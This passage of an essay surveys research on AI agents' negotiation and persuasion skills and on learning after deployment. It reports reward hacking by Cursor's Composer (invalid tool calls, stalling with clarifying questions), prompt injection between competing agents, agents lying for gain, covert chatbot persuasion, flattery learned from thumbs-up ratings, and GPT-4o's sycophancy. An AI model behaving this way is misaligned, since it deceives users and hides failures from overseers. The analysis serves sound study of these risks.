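A competition run from MIT also shows how much instructions alone can change the way an agent negotiates. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 entrants write prompts for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and then staged about 120,000 negotiations between them. Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied, but they took a smaller share of the deals they reached, while dominant agents took a larger share of theirs. Negotiation teachers have long said the same about people.

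### Which lessons carry over

These experiments used general-purpose models with no training for the task. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model for it, with 4 billion parameters. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning on six games. Players divide up objects or camping supplies in two of the games, haggle over a price in two, settle a five-part job contract in one, and arrange a meeting in one. The model gets a reward only at the end, based on how good the outcome is for the party it represents.

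Before training, the model was a poor representative. As a buyer, it opened below its target price only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after training. In one of the price games, reinforcement learning alone could not teach this because the untrained model opened low too rarely for there to be much to reward. The researchers first had to train it on examples. After separate training for each game, the small models averaged 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1, level with GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5, which scored 0.708.

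The researchers then tested each trained model on the five games it had not practised.

| Game used for training | Score on that game before | Score on that game after | Average change on the other five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing objects) | 0.583 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist (price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | +0.050 |
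| Marketplace (price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | +0.001 |
| Job Interview (five-part contract) | 0.479 | 0.594 | +0.026 |
| Calendar (meeting time) | 0.301 | 0.540 | −0.060 |

Training on either of the two price games greatly improved performance on the other. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Craigslist's average benefit came entirely from Marketplace, since scores on the other four games fell slightly on average. Training on arranging meetings cut the Craigslist score by almost half and the Job Interview score by about a third. Only training on Job Interview, a negotiation over a job contract and the most varied of the six games, improved scores on most of the others.

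This supports Reed's premise that skills do not carry far beyond what a model has practised, but the order of training also mattered. When one model learned all six games in turn, its Calendar score rose from 0.621 to 0.758 while it was practising the two games of dividing things, without more Calendar practice. An order planned around the measured effects gave a final average of 0.627, while one designed to go against them gave 0.562. A developer who knows which exercises help each other can therefore get further in simulation than the table suggests. But the scores all come from automated games, and moving from one simulation to another is a smaller step than moving from a simulation to negotiating with a hospital's suppliers.

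### When a model plays the person

This kind of training needs a stand-in for the other party, usually a user simulator, which is a model that plays a person. How well the training prepares an agent depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a real person.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, people and models played from the same positions, so their behaviour can be compared directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted deals without a counteroffer 79.8 per cent of the time, and people did so 56.3 per cent of the time. The model made an average of 0.52 promises per deal to support an opponent, compared with 0.06 for people. It kept 77.7 per cent of its agreements, compared with 65.4 per cent for people. An agent that practised against such a model would learn to expect help that people rarely offer and to rely on promises that people often break. This fits the pattern that *Divergent Minds, Convergent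 Baselines* found in other strategic games.

A helpful chatbot playing a person is easier to deal with than a real person because it gives too much away. A model that imitates people can also be too easy to deal with, because it makes too many mistakes. The Diplomacy tournament included an agent trained to find the best reply to a model of recorded human play. It ranked sixth, behind both versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the imitation model blundered badly more often than people do, so the agent learned to rely on those blunders.

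Simulators also have trouble judging how a negotiation felt. In a separate part of the MIT competition, 259 people negotiated with the entrants' agents and rated the experience. Vaccaro and colleagues found that models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.54, which means they accounted for a little under a third of the variation in people's ratings. Agents therefore learn this part of the skill poorly from a simulator. It matters for the hospitals because a supplier's feelings after a deal affect whether next year's negotiation starts well.

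An agent that practised only against models could easily learn tricks that are useless against people. One is prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other model wrongly treats as an instruction. Several entrants used it effectively in the competition.

These errors matter for safety tests as well as for training. If simulated people give in too easily, a test that uses them will tend to overstate how much an agent can influence real people. A test could also miss an ability that relies on something the simulated people lack, such as tiredness. A modest amount of data from real people would correct some of these errors, as the recorded games did for Diplomacy.

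### Persuading strangers

The strongest evidence that agents don't need live practice comes from persuasion, where researchers have measured the effects on real people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired people online with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The pairs typed messages about a British policy question, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers measured people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

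The models were more persuasive than two groups of skilled human persuaders. One group were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points further. The other group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the models moved it 5.9 points further. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job, live practice that the models lacked.

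More practice did not help the debaters much either. The researchers gave 43 of them a tool that showed how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person and what the model would have said instead, and let them practise against the model. After eight hours of this they gained 1.0 point, which could be chance.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. This kind of persuasion takes a lot of information and perhaps little insight into the listener, which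 may be why models can do it without practising on people.

The models were not completely without lessons from people, because developers commonly use human ratings in post-training, but that learning had finished before release.

In a separate experiment, the model also raised more money than the canvassers. Persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. The models' effect on political opinion also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

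### Getting the conversation

Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. In one group, after four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

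Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, and had a small effect on a broader measure of attitudes. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

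Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because even among people who heard the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert chatbot used a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 for the open one. Timing probably matters as well, because people answered questions straight after the open conversation, whereas many had heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the survey, Velez and colleagues estimated that hearing the argument had about two-fifths the effect of the open conversation, though this comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to the groups.

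Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The chatbot followed a fixed instruction and never found out which of its remarks had worked. One that learned from results might choose its openings better, though users rarely say when they have changed their minds about basic income. The hospitals' purchasing agent has an easier task, because a pharmacist who must approve a substitute product has to discuss it, and the agent learns at once from the decision whether its argument succeeded. For an agent at work, the open conversation is therefore the better guide, if the pharmacist is willing to read long messages.

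### What remains untested

Agents don't need live practice to handle a single conversation or a short negotiation. Ordinary, publicly released models can already do both about as well as trained people or better, and the strongest models available now are newer than those in these experiments. Developers can test for these abilities before release, as long as they try instructions that bring them out.

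These studies did not test alliances that last for months. A game of *Cooperate to Compete* ends when somebody wins, and the players owe each other nothing afterwards. Diplodocus and CICERO played anonymously, so nobody could carry a grudge from one game to the next. Hackenburg's persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the models' advantage may not hold against someone the audience knows and trusts. Velez's chatbot interacted with its users for three months, but it only made occasional remarks, and its task never depended on anyone keeping a promise.

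In games between models, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their opponent tended to take a slightly larger share of the surplus, and those with a worse reputation score took a considerably larger one. In the long run, reputation may reward the opposite behaviour. A bad reputation does an agent no harm in a one-off negotiation, but the hospitals may deal with the same glove supplier for ten years. An agent that had practised only on single deals would arrive with habits that save the hospitals money in the first year but could lose them money in the third.

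Political manoeuvring is the least tested of the four skills. The rules of all these games are fixed, so no player can practise changing them. Models' training data includes a great deal about how people change rules, and a suitable prompt might bring out more ability than anyone has seen. But that material may be mostly the commentary that Reed describes, in which case models would need to learn the rest on the job.

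A developer can test a price negotiation in an afternoon, but would need an organisation willing to host the agent for a year or more to test whether it can keep a coalition of five departments together through a change of budget and director. If the agent could keep notes, it would be learning from real people throughout the test.

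## How an agent keeps learning after release

An agent that works with real people for a year can change in four ways. It can draw on earlier parts of a long conversation, or write notes for later ones. Its developer can train it on users' reactions, or try several versions on users and keep the one that does best. Companies already use all four in commercial products, though the published examples come mostly from programming and office work.

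### Within one long conversation

Suppose the hospitals' purchasing agent spends six weeks bargaining with one supplier over infusion pumps, all in a single session. By the third week, the supplier has refused two requests for a lower price but quickly agreed to train the nurses for free. Because the earlier messages are still in its context, the agent can start asking for extras instead of discounts.

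*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for comparing the ways agents store experience, describes this kind of adaptation as nearly immediate but limited to the session. As the text grows, the model uses it less reliably. The software can replace older messages with a summary, but the agent then loses whatever the summary leaves out. A summary of the pump negotiations might keep the agreed price and drop the supplier's remark that its factory was half idle, which would be more useful next year.

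The adaptation normally ends with the session, so it doesn't count as acquisition, but some sessions never end. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, points out that tests usually reset an agent's surroundings after every task, while real deployments do not. Voss reports research by Romain Froger and colleagues, who found that agents became less reliable in sessions without resets, and that training them on sequences of tasks helped. More history therefore doesn't guarantee better negotiating. The purchasing agent might carry the wary tone it needed with a difficult pump supplier into talks with a glove supplier who has never caused trouble.

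### Notes and written procedures

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much stored notes help an agent with frozen weights. They work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

The agent worked for a simulated bank. Another language model played the customers, and the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and an attempt succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. One version of the agent kept no information between attempts. A second was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. A third also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

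After each conversation, the versions with memory wrote a rule that described a situation and what to do in it. An agent that had failed without seeing the right answer could only record what to avoid. Neither version could save notes during a conversation, so an agent that was confident but wrong could not store its mistake before the result was known.

With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the average success rate was 6.4 per cent without memory, 10.3 per cent with verdicts and 17.0 per cent with corrections. The three versions did about equally badly on their first attempts, and the gains came later. The agent with corrections solved, at least once, 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, while the agent with verdicts alone solved 5. Corrections also helped a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7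 per cent.

The purchasing agent is closer to the version in the experiment that got only verdicts. It learns whether a supplier signed, but not what a better negotiator would have written. If it sent a dozen messages before the deal, it may credit the wrong one. A supplier may also sign only because its warehouse is full, so the agent's verdicts are less informative than the experiment's feedback, which was always accurate.

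Tablan and colleagues ran each version only once. The agent also kept meeting the same situations, so the experiment doesn't show whether notes help with unfamiliar ones. Each task depended largely on one of the bank's rules. Learning such a rule, like learning that the finance department rejects forms without a cost code, makes an agent more useful, but it is weak evidence that notes can teach an agent to bargain.

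One model's notes did help another. With Claude's notes, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, more than it had while building its own. Claude also improved, from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent, by reading the weaker model's notes. If the hospitals replaced their agent with a rival company's, they could give the new agent the old one's notes, including any about which pages the manager reads.

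Written lessons can also interfere with each other. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same small model as its tasks change. Two of them repeatedly rewrite the model's instructions and leave its weights unchanged. Both improved quickly on a set of financial questions but got worse when the task changed to biology, and one lost nearly all of its gain. The bank agent declined less. Of the 13 tasks it could solve without memory, it still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections. This may be because it kept its rules separate and looked them up as needed.

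Companies already sell this kind of learning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes agents that save memories as they work. A scheduled process called dreaming reviews past sessions, looks for patterns across agents and reorganises the memories. Customers can let it update the memories automatically or review the changes first. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests. The lessons Anthropic mentions in Harvey's case are technical, such as workarounds for particular file types.

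The same process could find lessons about dealing with people. If each hospital in the group ran its own agent, a nightly review of all their deals might find that suppliers concede more often after an agent mentions a rival's bid, even if no single agent had made enough deals to detect the pattern. A person who reviewed the changes could decide whether the agents should use this tactic, but if updates were automatic, the agents would start using it the next morning.

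### Training on users' reactions

A developer can also change the weights, using what people do as the reward. Cursor, a programming software company, did this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

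Cursor's real reward was more complicated, but the effect was similar. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 per cent, so accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. A purchasing agent rewarded for its manager's approvals might likewise learn to propose only deals that the manager was sure to accept.

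In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' work with the current version. It turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and tests whether the new version has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, puts the whole cycle at about five hours, which allows more than four releases a day. The speed helps because training is more reliable when the rewards come from people's reactions to the current version rather than an older one.

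Cursor trains on real users for a reason similar to Reed's. It can build a close copy of a programmer's computer, but it finds the person using it much harder to simulate.

When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, but they can add up if a company repeats the cycle several times a day.

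Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It opens files and runs commands by issuing correctly formed requests, known as tool calls. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often the right response to an unclear request, so the habit was hard to recognise from any one conversation. Cursor caught it by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

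The purchasing agent could learn the same habit. Suppose it gets 1 point for a signed deal, loses 1 for a failed negotiation, and gets 0 while it waits for the manager to answer a question. If a deal has a 40 per cent chance of success, pursuing it yields 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 points on average. The agent scores higher by asking the manager another question about the requirements, which the manager may mistake for diligence.

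Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This seems right when the agent leaves out code the user needs. But users' objections offer less protection when the agent gets its reward by influencing the person who is supposed to object. For example, a manager who approves a poor deal in a hurry may be happy with the agent and not object.

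### Learning from what people say

People's messages contain more information than a yes or no. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, analysed over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only about 1 per cent expressed satisfaction.

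Jin and colleagues used such conversations in two ways. When a user had given feedback, the model rewrote its answer using that feedback, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. When there was no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, and a second model picked the best and the worst for that user. The second model based its choice partly on a persona, a written summary of what the user seemed to want in earlier conversations.

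Both methods give pairs of answers, y⁺ (preferred) and y⁻ (not preferred). For each pair, training adjusts the model to increase

σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, given the conversation and the persona, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the value responds to changes in the model. At the start, the two models are identical, so the value is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the value rises to 0.8 when β is 1.

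Suppose a pharmacist answers the purchasing agent's long message about a substitute product by asking only whether the dose is the same. The developer could pair the long message with a one-line rewrite and train the model to prefer the rewrite. Because the persona is part of the input, the model would also learn which people like short answers. The same method works with any criterion for choosing the better message. If the developer preferred messages that led the pharmacist to agree, the model would learn which arguments work on which kinds of people.

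In a test, ten participants preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's 72.6 per cent of the time for the method based on rewrites and 74.0 per cent for the other. Training on rewrites raised the score on an automated test of user preference by 23.4 points when a filter removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 without the filter. In the eight-method comparison, reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts was best at replacing outdated facts, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards. Noise would be a serious problem in negotiation, where a good offer can fail for reasons that the agent never finds out.

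Meta's experiment used a fixed set of old conversations in which people were reacting to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live loop but leave it for future work.

### Choosing between versions

A company can improve its agent by giving different versions to different users at random and keeping the version that gets the best results. This is called an A/B test, and it doesn't require training on anyone's reactions. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company uses A/B tests to find which of several checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, users prefer. Cursor also collects ratings and comments, and uses all of this to design tests and harder problems for the next round of training.

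The company that sells the purchasing agent could do this by changing only the agent's instructions. Suppose it writes ten versions whose true rates of closing deals average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best will typically be about 3 points above the average. If the company then writes ten variations on the winner, with the same spread, and repeats the process for a total of four rounds, the rate reaches about 62 per cent. This assumes that the company can measure each version accurately and that new variations keep offering as much room for improvement, which probably wouldn't last.

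Nobody in this process has to know why a version won. It might explain products more clearly or send more paperwork late on Friday. Each version can have frozen weights and no memory, so a tester who watched one for a month would see no learning, because the improvement comes from the company's choices. Customers can produce the same effect without any tests by cancelling agents that get poor prices and paying for ones that get better ones.

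### How the routes compare

Except for the row on choosing between versions, the table largely follows *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* and Cursor's account of its training.

| Route | How long the change lasts | How fast it comes | Can people read it? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Until the session ends or the software drops the text | From one message to the next | Yes, though the text doesn't show how the model uses it | Yes, by starting a new session |
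| Stored notes | Until someone deletes or replaces the note, or the agent stops finding it | After a single task | Yes, if the notes are in ordinary language | Yes, one note at a time |
| Weight updates | Indefinitely, though later training can overwrite it | About five hours per round in Cursor's loop | No | Only by restoring an earlier version, which also removes the other changes made since |
| Choosing between versions | As long as the company keeps the winner | As long as the test on users takes | The company sees the scores but may not know the reason for them | Yes, by bringing back an earlier version |

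Notes are the easiest to inspect and correct, but a model can absorb their content through further training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes methods that train a model to behave as it would with a certain text in front of it, so that it no longer needs the text. A company might do this with the purchasing agent's most useful notes so that the agent doesn't have to look them up. Deleting a note would then not remove the lesson from the model, and a reviewer could find no trace of the lesson in the agent's memory while the agent kept using it.

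### Pooled learning

By combining their results, many copies of an agent can learn much faster than one. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer wants to know whether opening with a question closes more deals than opening with a price. The true rates are 52 and 50 per cent. By the usual standards, the developer accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of deals it needs for each tactic is about

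7.85 × [0.52 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.50] / (0.52 − 0.50)²

which comes to roughly 9,800. The factor of 7.85 follows from the two standards. Testing both tactics takes about 19,600 deals. A human negotiator who makes 50 deals a year would need about 390 years, while 1,000 copies of an agent that each make ten deals a day would need about two days.

The benefit of knowing the answer also grows with the number of copies. Two extra points bring the human negotiator one more deal a year, which they would never notice, but bring the 1,000 copies 200 more deals a day. Copies that pool what they learn can therefore find and exploit advantages too small for any person to learn from experience, and perhaps too small for the people on the other side to notice.

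The calculation assumes that the copies choose between the tactics at random, that they learn the result of each deal quickly, and that the results are independent. The last assumption fails if the same suppliers keep coming back. Suppose each supplier makes 20 deals and always meets the same tactic, and the results of its deals have a correlation of 0.1. The developer then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many deals, which takes about six days instead of two. The problem is bigger if all the deals happen during an unusual week, such as one with a shortage of gloves. More copies would then give a more precise estimate of the tactic's effect that week, but wouldn't show whether it works in other weeks.

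The developer also has to allow for how many tactics it tries. If it used the same standard to compare the usual tactic with 100 others that work equally well, about five would appear to make a difference by chance. It would need a stricter standard, or a second test of the tactics that appeared better.

Counterparts must also keep responding in the same way for a lesson to stay useful. If suppliers take a month to recognise a tactic, copies of an agent that find it in two days can use it for four weeks and then look for another. A single human negotiator could not keep up. But a shared lesson also goes out of date for every copy at once. If the tactic's success rate fell to 48 per cent while the alternative's was 50 per cent, the copies would close 200 fewer deals a day than with the alternative until the system detected the change.

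Pooling results across copies of an agent cannot shorten the wait for each result, such as the two years before a change in a committee's membership shows its effect. But where results come quickly, pooling can make even political lessons learnable. One agent would need almost two centuries to compare two ways of presenting a rule change, while a thousand copies, each with its own committee, would need about ten weeks. This estimate assumes that the committees respond alike, and their alliances and histories may differ too much for an average across them to help with any one committee.

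Copies of an agent can pool lessons through shared notes, weight updates or a company's choice between versions, but separate conversations with no shared memory don't pool anything. Variety among the people involved may matter as much as the amount of data. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations with 1,268 users did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from only 10. An agent that learned from many hospitals would probably learn less about any one sales manager and more about what works on sales managers in general.

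### What companies use in late 2026

Long sessions are common in commercial agents, and stored notes are becoming common. When Anthropic announced its dreaming feature in May 2026, memory for its managed agents was in public beta, and only developers who requested access could use dreaming. Companies such as Cursor also choose between versions by testing them on users.

Live weight updates are in commercial use too, though it is harder to say how widely. Cursor has used them for Tab and Composer, and was looking into tailoring Composer to individual organisations. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August 2026, describes training a newer model in separate stages and doesn't mention the five-hour loop. Meta has trained social chatbots on people's reactions, while Jin and colleagues' method is still at the research stage. Neither Cursor's loop nor Jin and colleagues' experiment rewarded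 a model for winning concessions from a counterpart in a negotiation. The parts needed for such training exist, but the evidence that it would teach strategic social skill is still indirect.

AI safety researchers disagree about how quickly continual learning will spread. In a small survey, five of the seven who answered thought it less likely than not that agents capable of it would be widespread within three years. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI systems able to do most of the world's paid work would learn continually. Answers to each forecasting question differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

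Part of the disagreement is about what counts as continual learning. The survey defined it as learning new abilities efficiently, through lasting updates, without losing old ones. Two comments objected that this seemed to require changes to the weights. On that reading, an agent that writes its own procedures wouldn't qualify, however much its behaviour changed.

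## What systems have learned when people's reactions were the reward

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent to bargain or build alliances by practising on real people. The nearest evidence comes from systems that learned to get answers from strangers, keep people chatting or win their approval. They got better at these tasks, and one also learned to flatter people. In experiments with simulated people, models learned to lie and to single out the users who were easiest to exploit.

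### Learning which questions strangers answer

*Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned from the public on Instagram. It posted questions under people's photos, such as what kind of bird a picture showed, and used the answers to train a model that recognises things in images. Most people ignored the questions, so the agent also had to learn what to ask.

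Its reward was α × (interaction reward) + (1 − α) × (knowledge reward), with α between 0 and 1. The interaction reward was an estimate, learned from earlier replies, of whether a question would get a useful answer. The knowledge reward was higher for questions about things where the recognition model's predictions were uncertain.

Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, the share of the agent's questions that got a useful answer rose from 22 to 33 per cent. The share was 37 per cent when the researchers paid people to reword the questions, so the agent came fairly close to human editors. The agent came to ask more about colours and materials and less about why people were doing something, which takes more effort to explain. The recognition model's accuracy rose from 18 to 39 per cent.

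The researchers also ran versions with only one of the two rewards. The agent with only the knowledge reward asked longer and harder questions, and its answer rate fell to 12.3 per cent. The agent with only the interaction reward learned to get the most answers by asking easy questions about things like the colour of a shirt, but those answers did not improve the recognition model.

The agent did learn a social skill from the public, but the skill involved little strategy. The agent had single encounters with many people instead of repeated dealings with anyone, and the strangers who answered had nothing to lose. Crowd workers checked every question before the agent posted it, so the experiment doesn't show whether rude or misleading questions would have worked better.

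### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tuned the model behind these characters to make people use them more. Meta began with Llama 3.1, one of its general-purpose models, and produced 15 versions. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight reached users by April 2025.

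Each version went through the same cycle. Meta sampled users' conversations with the current version, removed those that failed its privacy and safety filters, and thinned out near-duplicates. Trained annotators then compared alternative replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta used their choices to train a preference model that could score any number of new replies.

Meta then generated several replies to each of many real messages, kept the best one if it scored high enough, and trained the new version to imitate it. Next, it used reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the main reward. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test, usually giving the new version to 10 per cent of users and comparing them with another 10 per cent who kept the old one.

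The main reward therefore came from annotators, but users influenced the result in two ways. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help choose training examples. Users' behaviour in the A/B test then showed whether the new version was an improvement. This process combined two of the routes described earlier, weight updates and choosing between versions, and produced roughly one version a month.

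Nie and colleagues report two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of time periods in the test week in which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at least once. Seven of the eight public versions improved engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, though they came from different versions.

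Part of version 10's 2.1 per cent gain in breadth came from letting characters send pictures without being asked, rather than from better conversation. Meta attributes only some of the overall growth in use to the model updates. Still, this is the strongest evidence that a company can steadily improve how well a model holds people's attention, because it comes from repeated controlled tests on real users.

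### Why old conversations were worth less

Meta also tested whether recent conversations are more useful for training than old ones. It continued the reinforcement learning of one partly trained model twice, once with conversations from the latest version's users and once with conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the fresh conversations had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

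The preference models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 60.8 per cent of comparisons from that month's interactive chats, in which annotators talked to a character themselves. On the next three batches, from October to December, it matched 50.3, 50.0 and 51.3 per cent, which is about chance. It did a little better on later batches of recorded conversations, at 56 to 58 per cent. A preference model whose training included the December data matched 66.9 per cent on that month's interactive chats.

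The chatbot was changing between batches, so annotators in each batch were choosing between kinds of replies that the older preference model had never seen. That could explain the result even if people's tastes stayed the same, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the strongest reading of Reed's conclusion, that agents must keep learning during deployment because people keep changing. If the annotators had reversed their tastes, adding the later data should have made the preference models worse at predicting the earlier choices, and it did not.

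The result therefore better fits the middle reading, that an agent needs data about how people respond to it in particular. Meta got most of that data from annotators, whom a company can hire before a release. The advantage of fresh conversations shows that old records lose value, but not that the agent has to learn while the public is using the product.

### Version 12 and the trouble with thumbs-up

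The one clear failure was version 12. A preference model trained on users' conversations rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with between 50 and 65 per cent for successful versions. A second preference model, trained on conversations from inside the company, did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 had learned to get high ratings from the model that scored it, the problem that gave Reed's essay its title.

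One symptom was excessive use of emojis. In a separate experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the preference model so it could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. A system can therefore pick up habits from its training conversations even when it isn't rewarded for them.

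Real users revealed version 12's flaws by losing interest in it. They would be less likely to reveal the flaws of a chatbot they enjoyed for bad reasons, which is the problem with thumbs-up ratings. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up from such data learns that flattery earns approval, although the user may have been rewarding something useful that came earlier.

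Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the character's final answer rather than to a clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The bias in Cursor's case ran the other way, and Composer learned to ask too many questions. Meta decided not to use the thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

It is harder to tell whether the chatbot still became more flattering. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. Users may simply have found the characters warmer and less annoying. Meta's response measures include refusals, lists and emojis, but not flattery.

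### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already run into this problem with a much larger audience. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

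OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

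A simple example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 70 per cent of the reward and approval for 30, the honest reply earns more, 0.71 against 0.62. If each counts for half, the flattering reply earns more, 0.70 against 0.65, and training can start to produce flattery even if nobody intended it.

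OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. So we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But Meta's finding that people give thumbs-up ratings to flattery makes OpenAI's explanation more believable.

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions instead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises the company for launching the update despite recognised issues, when its own published rules barred its models from being sycophantic.

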